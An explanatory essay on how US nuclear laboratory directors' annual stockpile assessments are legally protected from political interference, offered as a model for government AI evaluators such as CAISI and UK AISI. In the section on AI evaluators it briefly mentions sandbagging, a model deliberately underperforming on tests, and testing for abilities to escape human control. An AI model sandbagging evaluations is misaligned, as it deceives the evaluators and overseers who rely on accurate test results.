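# Nuclear laboratory directors' stockpile assessments as a model for independent AI evaluators

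## Nuclear weapons laboratories, government AI evaluators and political pressure

Three national security laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design the nuclear weapons in the United States stockpile and assess their condition. Once a year, each laboratory's director must report in writing whether the weapon types in the laboratory's care are still safe and reliable, and whether a nuclear test is needed to resolve any doubt. The report goes through the Secretaries of Energy and Defense to the President, and then to Congress. By law, the secretaries may not alter it, and nobody may punish a director for giving a professional view to the President or Congress.

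Governments have recently hired experts to test frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, for abilities that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. In the United States they work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and in Britain at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Like the laboratory directors, these evaluators report to politicians who may want a different answer from the one they give. Could a law that protects technical judgments about warheads also protect those about AI models?

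### The stockpile and who answers for it

The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024), and shrank greatly after the Cold War. Officials sort it by weapon type. *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted nine types, including the B61 bomb and the W88 submarine missile warhead. Weapons of one type share a design, so a flaw in one W88 may be present in all of them.

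Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive package, the part that releases the nuclear energy. Sandia designs the parts that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, and fits the complete weapon to its missile or aircraft. Two laboratories therefore design each weapon type, Sandia and either Los Alamos or Livermore.

| Laboratory | Founded | Weapon types, for example | Operator in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
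| Los Alamos (New Mexico) | 1943 | B61, W76, W88 | Triad National Security: Battelle, Texas A&M University, University of California |
| Lawrence Livermore (California) | 1952 | W80-1, W87-0, B83 | Lawrence Livermore National Security: Bechtel, University of California, Battelle and others |
| Sandia (New Mexico and California) | 1949 | Non-nuclear parts of all types | A subsidiary of Honeywell |

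As the last column shows, contractors run the laboratories. The government owns the sites and pays for the work, but a director works for a company or consortium and is not a civil servant. This separates the director from the cabinet, but only slightly, because the contractor needs the government's contract.

The laboratories' customer is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department. A Senate-confirmed under secretary leads the agency, which oversees the laboratories and the factories that make weapon parts. NNSA asked Congress for $32.80 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $27.44 billion for work on warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

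The Defense Department supplies the missiles, submarines and aircraft, and tells the Energy Department what the warheads must be able to do. The two departments meet in the Nuclear Weapons Council, which Congress created in 1987 and which assembles the annual package of reports. *The Nuclear Weapons Council* (Spivey, 2023) lists six voting members, five from the defense side and the head of NNSA. One of the five is the commander of US Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war and picks the targets. The commander also writes a yearly report on the stockpile, including its military effectiveness.

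The people who assemble the package have a stake in its contents. The laboratories' findings may reflect badly on the program that the head of NNSA runs, and the Pentagon's members depend on the weapons. This makes a rule against altering the directors' reports more important than it would be if a neutral party assembled the package.

### Why the end of testing left the country relying on judgment

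The United States carried out 1,054 explosive nuclear tests. According to GAO, underground testing was a critical part of evaluating and certifying warheads until 1992. If designers doubted a weapon, they could detonate one underground in Nevada and measure the result.

In 1992 Congress passed a nine-month halt to nuclear testing. President Clinton extended it the next year and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the government kept the halt as policy.

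As the weapons age, their metals, plastics and explosives change, and replacement parts never exactly match the ones that were tested. To monitor these changes, the Energy Department set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1993, which studies the weapons without nuclear explosions. Every year, technicians examine at least one weapon of each type at the Pantex plant in Texas, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025). Sandia's "superfuge" accelerates, spins, shakes and jolts hardware all at once, because hardware reacts differently to combined stresses. In Nevada, scientists run subcritical experiments, in which high explosives drive plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2024, the Congressional Research Service counted 34 of these experiments since the testing halt began.

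This work produces measurements of parts and models that tie the parts together, but somebody still has to judge whether a change in a component would matter in a weapon that nobody is allowed to detonate. In *The state of the nuclear stockpile*, the Los Alamos director, Mason (2021), described a letter to the President about the laboratory's "confidence" in its weapons. That word seems right, because the letter is one person's signed opinion, although about 14 months of work by more than 1,000 people go into it, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence*. An outsider would find it hard to catch a director shading that opinion, because there is no explosion to compare it with and the contents are classified.

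The opinion also bears directly on the political fight over whether to end the halt in nuclear testing. Each report must address whether a test is necessary, and either answer helps one side.

That fight has resumed. In the fall of 2025 President Trump directed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department does the testing, and that later statements by the Vice President and the defense secretary did not clarify whether the order meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Members of Congress were still asking NNSA about testing policy at hearings in April and May 2026. In September, Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported the Russian view that Washington's approach had put the great powers' voluntary halt to testing in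 doubt. When NNSA (2026) announced an underground blast in Nevada on September 30, it stressed that the explosive was chemical and that the purpose was to improve detection of other countries' tests.

### What a government AI evaluator does

CAISI cannot require developers to give it access to their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements that let government staff examine a model before its public release. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

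The staff then test for dangerous abilities by setting the model problems in fields such as hacking or biology and seeing how far it gets. The unit's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main concerns. (CAISI took this name in 2026, and its parent institute is NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.) A common measure is "uplift", which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model's help than without it. NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift until February 2027, so the methods are not yet settled. The British institute also tests for abilities that would help a model escape human control, such as copying itself to other computers.

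A separate set of tests covers safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers try to get around these safeguards, which is called jailbreaking, and record how much work it takes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the expert effort needed for a jailbreak differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. It also reports that the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. The 40-fold figure applies to certain kinds of malicious request, and safeguards vary a good deal between models, so it should not be read as a general trend.

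Finally, the evaluator reports to officials and sometimes to the public. For example, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and judged that it trailed the leading American models.

Like the weapons laboratories, AI evaluators must judge from partial tests what would happen in an event that nobody wants to observe. Evaluators can run the model, whereas Los Alamos cannot detonate a warhead, but they cannot let the model help with a real attack to see whether the attack works. In both cases, a superior who dislikes the experts' conclusion can say that they are guessing.

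AI evaluators have weaker evidence, though. The laboratories can draw on the records of a thousand nuclear explosions, while AI evaluators have a few years of experience with products that companies replace every few months. Evaluators must also account for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, which is not a problem with warheads.

### Four kinds of political pressure

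A superior who dislikes a technical finding can try to stop the report. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed press accounts in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. CAISI later posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, so the halt was not total. Officials may still see findings under a publication ban, but the ban keeps those findings from anyone outside the government who might ask what officials did about them.

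Rewriting a report attracts less attention, and the easiest way to do it is to leave something out. *EPA's cancer-risk data has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the Environmental Protection Agency was still publishing its air pollution data, but that the latest release lacked a key part of the analysis, on cancer risk. Whatever the reason for the omission, it shows how an agency can publish a document on schedule and under its own name without the part that people would act on, and a reader who had never seen an earlier edition might not notice.

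The threat of punishment can influence an author before anyone is punished. Two former officials described pressure on CAISI to the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). They withheld their names to avoid repercussions for people still working there. This is evidence that they feared reprisals, but not that any occurred. Fear is still enough to make a careful person soften a sentence, and if they do so in the first draft, an investigator will find no trace of the change later.

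The last method is to deny the office money or access. Underfunding can leave an office too small to write a report, so nobody has to suppress it. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon has cut its independent weapons testing office. The Pentagon says the cuts save money, while critics say they risk costly mistakes. This method is probably the hardest of the four to forbid, because a budget cut can always have another motive and Congress can hardly promise an office its funding forever. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

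A protection against only one of the four methods may do little more than change the form of the pressure, because a superior can switch to another. If the law forbids rewriting, dismissal becomes more tempting, and if it forbids dismissal, the superior can still use the budget.

### Independence from superiors and independence from the maker

People who call an evaluator "independent" may mean that politicians cannot dictate its findings or that it has no stake in the product. An office can be independent in one of these senses but not the other.

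The weapons laboratories have some independence from politicians. Their directors work for contractors, and Congress has declared that advice on the stockpile should be "scientifically based, without regard for politics" and has backed this up with specific protections. But the laboratories have very little independence from the weapons' maker, because they make the weapons themselves. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* has an official assess a weapon type to the extent that the official is "directly responsible" for it. Each laboratory, including Livermore, therefore generally assesses the warheads it designed, though there are exceptions such as the W80, which Livermore took over from Los Alamos by 2005.

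A nuclear laboratory's interests could bias its stockpile assessments in either direction. It has a reason to vouch for its weapon designs because its reputation depends on them, but it also relies on funding for repairs and research, which gives it a reason to find problems.

The system has some safeguards. The law requires red teams, which include experts from the other laboratories, to challenge each assessment. Laura McGill, the Sandia director who signed that laboratory's letter in September 2025, credited three independent teams with raising questions to make sure that nothing had been missed. Strategic Command also has its own panel of technical advisers. But these reviewers come from a small pool. According to GAO, most of Strategic Command's advisers had retired from the laboratories or the military or had held positions with big defense contractors. The University of California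 and Battelle both belong to the consortia that run Los Alamos and Livermore, the rival design laboratories.

CAISI is in nearly the opposite position. It builds no frontier models, so it has no design to defend, but it is vulnerable to political pressure. Axios reported that its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic "have been renegotiated" to reflect directives from the Commerce secretary. By November 2026, its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that findings might end up "altered or muted" in deference to the tech industry. If they are right, AI companies can influence CAISI through its political superiors, so its lack of political independence also makes it less independent of the companies it evaluates.

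Others see the White House link as an advantage, because it could bring the unit prominence and perhaps money. This argument may be underrated, since the laboratory directors also write to the President and few people think this compromises them. Closeness to political leaders does less harm when they receive the expert's assessment unaltered and Congress receives the same text.

Unlike the laboratories, CAISI depends on companies for access to what it evaluates. The government owns the warheads, so Pantex can open one up every year without a supplier's permission. An AI evaluator can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. If the developer withdraws consent, the evaluator has nothing to report, and a rule requiring reports to be passed on unaltered would not help.

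## How the directors' reports became law and what the law says

The rule against altering the directors' reports dates from 2002. By then the directors had been reporting for several years under a presidential order, which any later president could have cancelled. Congress added other legal protections both before and after 2002, so three sections of federal law now cover the subject.

### A condition of the test ban

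On August 11, 1995, President Clinton announced support for a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. He also ordered a yearly report and certification, meant to ensure that American nuclear weapons stayed safe and reliable without testing, and attached six conditions, or "safeguards", to American membership of the treaty. *FY 1999 Report* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 1999), a review of the yearly process for Congress, reprinted the safeguards. Safeguards A to E were mostly promises to maintain things such as the stewardship program, modern laboratories and the ability to resume testing.

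Safeguard F provided a way out of the treaty. If the Secretaries of Defense and Energy told the President that they could no longer certify high confidence in a weapon type they considered critical to deterrence, the President, after consulting Congress, would be prepared to withdraw and conduct whatever tests the problem required.

The laboratory directors appear in Safeguard F only as advisers to the two Secretaries, alongside the Nuclear Weapons Council and the commander of Strategic Command. Their advice could help to end a treaty, but the President would hear it from cabinet members who might strongly support that treaty. A Secretary could also certify the weapon despite a director's concerns.

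The Council wrote guidance for the yearly process in 1996, according to GAO. As Agnew and colleagues described it, each director sent a letter to the two Secretaries, and the Council then drafted the Secretaries' letter to the President. The laboratories' technical reports accompanied that letter as background. The directors' letters are not on the list of enclosures, so it is unclear whether a president normally saw them. By custom, though no law required it, the President then wrote to Congress that no problem required a nuclear test.

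The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1994 required the President to report to Congress each year on any concerns that the stewardship program had raised about the stockpile. In 1996 Congress added a requirement for the heads of the nuclear weapons laboratories and production plants. They had to tell an assistant secretary of energy about any problem they identified with a "significant bearing on confidence" in a weapon's safety or reliability. The assistant secretary had to send the report, with any comments, to the defense committees in Congress and to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, so a director's written warning could reach Congress without going through the President.

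### Protecting directors who disagree

Clinton sent the test-ban treaty to the Senate on September 22, 1997. The protection clause became law on November 18 as part of that year's defense authorization act. An older edition of the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability* includes the findings that Congress attached to the clause. Congress found that existing laboratory techniques were not good enough to certify the stockpile into the future, and that it was essential for the President to receive honest opinions, "including dissenting views", from technical experts.

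The timing suggests that members of Congress wanted the directors to be able to speak freely about the treaty, which they would have to discuss at Senate hearings in 1999. But Congress did not link the clause to the treaty debate, and the clause remained law after the Senate rejected the treaty.

The original clause barred any "representative of the President" from acting against or otherwise constraining a director for presenting individual views to the President, the National Security Council or Congress. It also protected the heads of four production plants, the members of the Nuclear Weapons Council and the commander of Strategic Command. Congress defined the President's representatives as Senate-confirmed officials of the two departments, members of the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officials of the White House budget office.

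That definition left out the contractors who employ the directors. A contractor could have removed an inconvenient director to please the government without violating the clause, as long as no official on the list was involved.

### The Foster Panel on honest answers

Even a director who is free to report problems needs staff to look for them. In the defense act for fiscal year 1999, Congress set up a panel of private citizens to examine the yearly process. The panel became known as the Foster Panel, after its chairman, John Foster.

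In its first report, the panel found no reason to question the results so far, but it warned that problems might arise as the weapons aged and the old test records became less relevant. Agnew and colleagues wrote that if everyone treated certification as the goal, the process could decay into a "looking-good" exercise in which nobody asked hard questions. They wanted assessors to face no penalty for an answer that was politically "wrong". They considered a certification successful if it was accurate, whether or not it was favorable, and thought only the nation's leaders should weigh political considerations.

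The panel also noticed that the official reviews of the stockpile were less independent than they looked. The Energy Department, the Council and Strategic Command all relied on the same detailed technical work, which nobody above the level of the military's project officers examined closely. Several signatures based on the same evidence give less assurance than they seem to, and much therefore depends on how candidly the laboratories describe that evidence.

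The certification documents had always carried a classification level that suited a finding of no need to test, and an unfavorable finding would have required a higher one. The panel thought this could discourage people from reporting bad news, so it recommended classifying all future reviews, reports and letters.

Congress then ordered the two Secretaries to classify their memorandum to the President. Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2001) welcomed the change in *FY 2000 Report to Congress*. They reasoned that if the memorandum was secret every year, nobody could infer a problem from the absence of a public one. That seems right, but secrecy also prevents the public from learning from the documents whether the Secretaries agree with the directors.

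The same report shows how an accurate document can mislead. In formal reliability reports, the laboratories had always counted a weapon's nuclear components as 100 percent reliable. There had been too few relevant nuclear tests to calculate a figure, so experts judged that the components would work. The reliability figure for a whole weapon therefore described only its non-nuclear parts. Officials could pass that figure to the President unchanged, and a president who did not know how the laboratories had produced it would be too confident in the weapon.

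In its last report, the Foster Panel (2002) wanted the directors to give a fuller account of problems and possible remedies. Under presidential guidance, they had to say only whether a technical problem required a return to nuclear testing. A director could truthfully answer "no" while worrying about many other things, such as a part that nobody could manufacture any more.

The panel also thought that the laboratories had grown complacent and too often found reasons not to investigate when somebody raised a possible way for a weapon to fail. It proposed that each design laboratory set up a red team to look for possible failures, and that the rival laboratory also review the work. It wanted every director to assess every warhead type each year, including those that another laboratory had designed.

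### The 2002 Act

The panel had asked the President to revise the guidance, and President Bush had reaffirmed the yearly process in 2001, but Congress put the process into law less than nine months after the panel's last report. The Act of December 2, 2002 required the directors and the commander to report each year. The Secretaries had to send those reports to the President unaltered, and the President had to forward them to Congress, which until then had relied on custom to receive them.

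Congress included several of the panel's ideas in the Act. According to GAO, the directors now had to summarize their red teams' findings and assess whether their scientific tools were adequate, whether the factories could find and fix problems, and whether the country was ready to conduct a test.

Congress was stricter than the panel about red teams. The panel would have let each laboratory choose its own outsiders, such as retired designers, but the Act required experts from both of the other laboratories. Congress was more timid than the panel about the directors' responsibilities. It made each director responsible only for the weapon types in that laboratory's care, so the Livermore director does not give the President a separate yearly opinion on a Los Alamos warhead. Any doubts Livermore's experts have are reported upward mainly in a summary that the Los Alamos director writes.

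### What Congress changed later

In 2009 Congress partly addressed this weakness by allowing the head of NNSA to set up "dual validation teams". Each team consists of weapons experts from the design laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead. They get all the data from inspections and past nuclear tests, and must do their own calculations and experiments.

In the 1990s the laboratories had tried something similar, called dual revalidation, on the W76 submarine warhead. It took about three and a half years, and Agnew and colleagues calculated that reviewing the whole stockpile at that rate would take more than 30 years. They still thought it was worth continuing in a faster form, but according to their second report, the Energy Department had no plans as of early 2001 to do another. The 2009 amendment says only that the head of NNSA "may" establish the teams, so the most thorough form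 of review is optional, and the decision belongs to the person who runs the program under review.

Congress made two larger changes in 2013. On January 2 it widened the protection clause, which now applies to any individual and covers more subjects. The House Subcommittee on Strategic Forces gave the reason in an April 2012 draft, *H.R. 4310—FY13 National Defense Authorization Bill*. It believed that national leaders needed the "objective, independent, and unfiltered professional opinions" of the country's nuclear weapons experts, and that the President, the National Security Council and Congress should have direct access to them.

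The subcommittee's draft would also have ordered NNSA and the Pentagon to create classified mail channels, because a director cannot send Congress secret information by ordinary mail. The present clause omits that provision. A director's right to send a secret opinion is less useful if the only secure mailroom belongs to the people the director is criticizing.

The second change came on December 26, 2013, when Congress added the fallback briefing. It also moved the Secretaries' deadline from March 1 to February 1, which gave the President six weeks instead of two to forward the reports. These changes look like an attempt to keep the White House from holding up the package. The earlier deadline removed an excuse for delay, and the briefing made delay a less effective way to keep Congress uninformed.

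Congress later made smaller amendments. In 2021, for example, it told the directors to cover cybersecurity when they judge their tools and to state how much confidence they have in the factories' methods.

In December 2025 Congress repealed the old sections and restated them in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. The annual report moved from 50 U.S.C. 2525 to 10 U.S.C. 6117, urgent reports from 50 U.S.C. 2533 to 10 U.S.C. 6124, and the protection clause from 50 U.S.C. 2538 to 10 U.S.C. 6126. The move seems to have changed little in substance. For the protection clause, the official notes list only altered margins and deleted headings.

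### The annual report, clause by clause

Section 6117 of the U.S. Code requires reports from the three laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command, who must assess each weapon type for which they are directly responsible. The law uses the term "assessment," whereas Clinton's order used "certification," and laboratory officials distinguish between the two. They told GAO that a director certifies a warhead once, when it meets its military requirements, and that the certification lasts until it is withdrawn or the warhead is retired. The yearly assessment determines whether the warhead still meets the same standards.

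Each report must also state whether one or more underground nuclear tests are necessary to resolve a problem. An official who answers "yes" must identify the specific tests and explain why nothing else would work. The law doesn't require a similar defense of a "no", which makes it somewhat easier to answer "no".

An official who answers "no" must still identify any tests that are unnecessary but "might have value", say what that value would be, and judge whether the country is ready to carry them out. A director can therefore express a doubt without calling for a test. A president who wants to test for other reasons may also find a list of candidate tests in the directors' reports.

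The directors also have duties that the commander does not. Besides judging the tools of the laboratories and factories, they must summarize the findings of their red teams and of any dual validation team. They must also summarize "significant finding investigations", the formal inquiries that follow when an inspection finds something abnormal. Congress added the requirement to summarize these investigations in 2013. It makes omissions harder to hide, because each investigation leaves its own records, which someone can check against the report.

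The red teams review and challenge the laboratory's assessment, then give their findings to the director, not the President. The director must then provide "a concise summary" of the findings and discuss them. The words "without change" bar the Secretaries from altering the director's report, but the section has no similar protection for what a red team gives the director.

Perhaps the most useful clause in the section requires every report to identify and discuss "any matter having an adverse effect" on the official's ability to make an accurate assessment. GAO listed this duty under the commander's report, but in the present text it applies to the directors too. The clause is broad enough to cover missing data, a broken test facility or a shortage of experienced designers, and presumably a superior who withheld information. Keeping quiet about such an obstacle would break the law, so a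 director who reports one can point out that the law required it. The Secretaries may not edit the report, so an official who obstructs an assessment risks having the obstruction reported to Congress.

The law then sets a timetable.

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| December 1 | The three directors and the Strategic Command commander | Send their reports to the Secretary of Energy or Defense, and to the Nuclear Weapons Council |
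| February 1 | The Secretaries of Defense and Energy | Send every report to the President without change, with their own conclusions |
| March 15 | The President | Forward everything to Congress |
| March 30, if the President missed the March deadline | The directors and the commander | Brief the congressional defense committees on their reports |

The Secretaries may disagree with a director. They may comment on each report, and they must reach their own conclusions about the whole stockpile. The President may add comments too. This is sensible, because the Secretaries answer for policy and will sometimes have good reasons to take a different view. But they cannot hide the disagreement, since anyone who receives their comments also receives the report itself.

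The law explicitly requires only the Secretaries to pass on the reports "without change." The President must then forward "the matters received" from the Secretaries, which include the unaltered reports, so Congress should also receive them unaltered. The Nuclear Weapons Council receives a copy of each report, but the section gives it no power to edit them.

The rule covers a report only once the director has submitted it, so it does not stop anyone from arguing over the wording of a draft in November. It also does not cover the executive summary that the Council writes for the package. The summary can be less critical than the reports, and busy readers may read only the summary.

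Finally, the whole package must be "in classified form only". Congress adopted the Foster Panel's view that experts are more candid if outsiders can't tell good news from bad. But secrecy also limits who can enforce the law. Only people cleared to read a report could notice that a Secretary had altered it, and they would need to know what the original said. The director is the obvious person to tell them, so the rule on transmission depends largely on the director's freedom to speak.

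### The routes to Congress

The directors' yearly reports reach Congress only through the Secretaries and the President, but the directors have some ways of reaching Congress directly.

The fallback briefing is the one connected to the yearly report. If the President has not forwarded the package by March 15, the directors and the commander "shall" brief the defense committees by March 30. They need no permission, and a superior who told them not to attend would be telling them to break the law. Because the briefing is compulsory, nobody can accuse the directors of disloyalty for attending.

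A briefing gives the committees less than a report would, because they hear an account of the findings but the section does not say that they get the text. The directors would also have no duty to brief anyone if the president met the deadline with a complete package, even with a dismissive comment attached. They would then have to ask for a meeting or wait for an invitation.

The protection clause lets a director give Congress professional views at any time of year, whether or not the yearly package is late. But it does not require a director to do so, and a director who chooses to complain takes a greater personal risk than one who appears because the law requires it.

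In December 2024, Congress created another direct route for the directors to reach it. A laboratory director who decides that a federal regulation could prevent NNSA from maintaining the stockpile without explosive testing must notify Congress within 15 days. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the notice must be unclassified, although it may have a classified annex. A director who thinks that a warhead is failing, however, has to report it in secret. This difference makes some sense, since a foreign government could exploit news of a failing warhead far more easily than news of a harmful regulation.

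### Urgent reports

A yearly report can come too late for a newly discovered defect. Section 6124 of the U.S. Code, *Reports on critical difficulties at national security laboratories*, covers such cases and continues the 1996 duty. It requires the head of a laboratory or production plant to report a serious difficulty to the head of NNSA "as soon as practicable after discovery". The head of NNSA then has 10 days to send the report, with any comments, to the defense committees and the Secretaries.

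This route is much shorter than the yearly one. The report passes through one official instead of two Secretaries and a President, and it reaches Congress within days. A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Nuclear Weapons Council*, also requires the Council to send Congress a report on any analysis it makes of such a difficulty. This fits with what officials told GAO. They said they would notify the President and Congress at once of an urgent need for a nuclear test, rather than announce it through the yearly process.

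The difficulty must have a "significant" bearing on confidence in a weapon, and the head of the laboratory or plant first decides whether it does. A cautious director could call a problem minor and save it for the yearly report. That report must list current investigations, which provides some check on this, but only months later.

### The protection clause today

The current protection clause is in section 6126 of the U.S. Code, *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability*, and differs from the original in several ways.

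| | 1997 version | Present version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must not interfere | Listed representatives of the President | Any individual, including those representatives |
| Whom the clause protects | Heads of laboratories and production plants, Nuclear Weapons Council members, the Strategic Command commander | Heads of laboratories and production plants, Nuclear Weapons Council members |
| Which views | "Individual views" on the safety, security, effectiveness and reliability of the stockpile | "Professional views" on the safety, security, reliability or credibility of the stockpile and nuclear forces, and on the facilities that support them |
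| Exception | None | The budget process |

The most valuable change is probably the replacement of "a representative of the President" with "no individual". The new wording closes the gap that the 1997 version left around the contractors, because it covers executives at the company that employs a director. It also covers junior officials whom the Senate never confirmed.

The clause still protects the commander of Strategic Command, although Congress deleted its separate mention of that officer in 2019. That mention had become redundant because the clause protects every member of the Nuclear Weapons Council, and the commander has been a member since 2006, according to the U.S. Code. The protection now depends on Council membership, so if Congress removed the commander from the Council, it would also end the protection, perhaps without intending to.

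A small change in wording may also have weakened the directors' protection against reprisals. The 1997 version forbade action against a director "for presenting" views, which plainly describes a reprisal. The present version forbids anyone to "take any action against, or otherwise constrain" a director "from presenting" them. A lawyer defending a dismissal could argue that these words forbid silencing a director beforehand but not firing one afterwards. The argument is weak, because a ban on "any action against" a person would have little point if it allowed firing them, and the Subcommittee on Strategic Forces said it wanted directors to share their views freely, but the law should be worded to rule it out.

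### What the text leaves out

Section 6126 states what is prohibited but sets no penalty for anyone who punishes a director. It gives the director no remedy, such as reinstatement, compensation or a right to sue, and names no office to investigate complaints. A director who suffered a reprisal would have to rely on Congress to respond by holding hearings or by holding up funding and appointments. That prospect may deter reprisals when the defense committees care about the subject and disagree with the administration, but it is a weak deterrent when they agree with the administration or are busy with other matters.

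The directors also have no fixed term, and neither section 6117 nor section 6126 limits the grounds for dismissing them. Anyone who removes a director for an unwelcome opinion can cite management failings or a wish for new leadership, and there will usually be some evidence for either at a large laboratory. The clause would apply only if somebody proved the real motive, and it provides no forum for doing so.

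The government can also put pressure on the contractor. The clause forbids action against "a director", which does not clearly include giving the laboratory's contract to another company, even if the director loses the job as a result.

Section 6126 protects only the heads of the laboratories and plants and the members of the Council. It does not protect a physicist who finds a crack in a component or a red team member who says that the laboratory's answer is wrong, though other whistleblower laws may help them. A director can report only what the staff are willing to bring forward, so a superior who cannot safely threaten the director might get the same result by threatening the people who brief the director.

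The clause covers views that a director presents to the President, the National Security Council or Congress. It does not cover speeches, interviews or articles. This limit makes sense because much of what the directors know is secret, and a government can reasonably want to hear about a defective warhead before the public does. But if an administration misdescribed the directors' findings in public, a director who publicly corrected it would be unprotected. The director could safely complain to a congressional committee instead and hope that a member spoke up.

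The last gap concerns money. Since 2013 the clause has protected a director's views on the laboratories and factories that support the weapons, but Congress added that this part must not "affect the interagency budget process". In that process the departments and the White House budget office settle what the President will request from Congress. The exception presumably keeps directors from using the clause to get around those negotiations. It does not apply to their views on the weapons themselves, so a director who says a warhead is unreliable still has full protection.

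The line is harder to draw when a director says that a warhead may become unreliable because the government will not pay for a new plutonium facility. That statement is both a technical judgment and a complaint about the budget, and officials in the budget office could call it either. The clause specifically forbids those officials, among others, to retaliate, which suggests that Congress thought they might. But the exception gives them their best defense if they do.

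Other officials have a better route than the directors for complaints about the budget. The commander of Strategic Command must assess each year whether the President's budget meets the needs of the stockpile, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must then send that assessment unchanged to the defense committees. A member of the Nuclear Weapons Council who disagrees with the Council's own review of the budget must explain why in writing, and the explanation goes to Congress with the review. The directors can describe the effects of a shortage in their yearly reports, where they must judge whether their tools are adequate, but no law requires them to assess whether the budget is large enough.

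## One assessment cycle, from warhead inspection to the President

The best public account of how the yearly reports are produced is a 2007 GAO study, requested by a House subcommittee. GAO's auditors read the main reports from the 2005 and 2006 cycles and interviewed the officials who produced them, as well as congressional staff and former National Security Council staff who had received them. The study describes who wrote each document and who could comment on it, but omits the findings on particular warheads, which are secret.

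A cycle took about 14 months. For the 2005 cycle, the laboratories began their technical analysis in December 2004, and the Nuclear Weapons Council finished its summary at the end of February 2006. The process produced seven kinds of report.

| Report | Who wrote it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report on each weapon type | Staff of the responsible design laboratory and of Sandia | Laboratory directors, NNSA, the military |
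| Red team report | Experts from all three laboratories | The director whose laboratory they reviewed |
| Director's report | Each laboratory director | The two Secretaries and the Council |
| Advisers' report | Strategic Command's panel of technical advisers | The commander |
| Commander's report | The commander of Strategic Command | The two Secretaries and the Council |
| Project officers' report on each weapon type | A joint group from the military, NNSA and the laboratories | The Council |
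| Report on Stockpile Assessments | The Council, for the two Secretaries | The President, then Congress |

The Report on Stockpile Assessments went to the White House. It contained the directors' and the commander's reports in full, a letter from the Secretaries and the Council's executive summary. It did not include the technical or red team reports, so the President and Congress depended on the directors to say what was in them.

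### Inspecting the weapons

The evidence starts with surveillance, the yearly examination of weapons chosen at random from the stockpile. Technicians take each weapon apart in a controlled way so they can see anything abnormal and keep the parts for later tests.

NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) describes the tests that follow. Technicians rebuild some of the weapons as flight-test units, with real non-nuclear parts, substitutes for the nuclear materials, and instruments that transmit data. The Air Force or the Navy then flies them on its own aircraft and missiles. Other parts go to laboratory test beds, where equipment feeds them the mechanical, electrical and radio signals they would receive in use. Sandia does most of its testing at a laboratory beside the Pantex plant and at a range near Tonopah, Nevada, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs director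 signs annual stockpile assessment letter* (2023).

When something looks wrong, analysts decide whether it warrants a significant finding investigation. Investigators try to find the cause, how many weapons have the problem and whether it affects safety or performance. They may search old data, run new experiments on the material or repeat a major test. NNSA says an investigation can last several yearly cycles, so a director may have to give an opinion on a weapon while a known defect is still unexplained.

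The laboratories could not always inspect as many weapons as they planned. GAO found that limits on the work at Pantex had contributed to a backlog, which affected the laboratories' ability to make a complete assessment. The technical reports had to describe any backlog and its effects, and in the years before GAO's study they had drawn attention to the problems at Pantex. This is modest evidence of candor, since NNSA oversees Pantex and also pays the laboratories.

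### Margins and uncertainties

Surveillance can show that a part has changed, but not always whether the change matters. This problem is worst for the nuclear explosive package, because its parts work together so quickly, and at such extreme temperatures and pressures, that nobody can test some of them outside a nuclear explosion, as GAO explained in a 2006 report. The old nuclear tests help less than their number suggests, because designers mostly wanted broad results such as the size of the explosion and designed only a few tests to measure the uncertainties in a particular part.

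In 2001 Los Alamos and Livermore began developing a method for this problem, called "quantification of margins and uncertainties". Experts draw up a watch list of the factors that matter most to a weapon's operation. For each factor they define acceptable performance and failure. They then estimate the margin, which is the distance between expected performance and the minimum required, and the uncertainty, which is how far off those figures could be. Dividing the margin by the uncertainty gives a "confidence ratio".

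In a hypothetical example, a component must deliver 8 units of output. When new, it delivers an estimated 10 units, with an uncertainty of 0.8. Some years later, aging has lowered the estimate to 9 units. The uncertainty has risen to 1.1 because the experts know less about how the old material behaves.

| | New | Aged |
|---|---|---|
| Required output | 8 | 8 |
| Estimated output | 10 | 9 |
| Margin | 2 | 1 |
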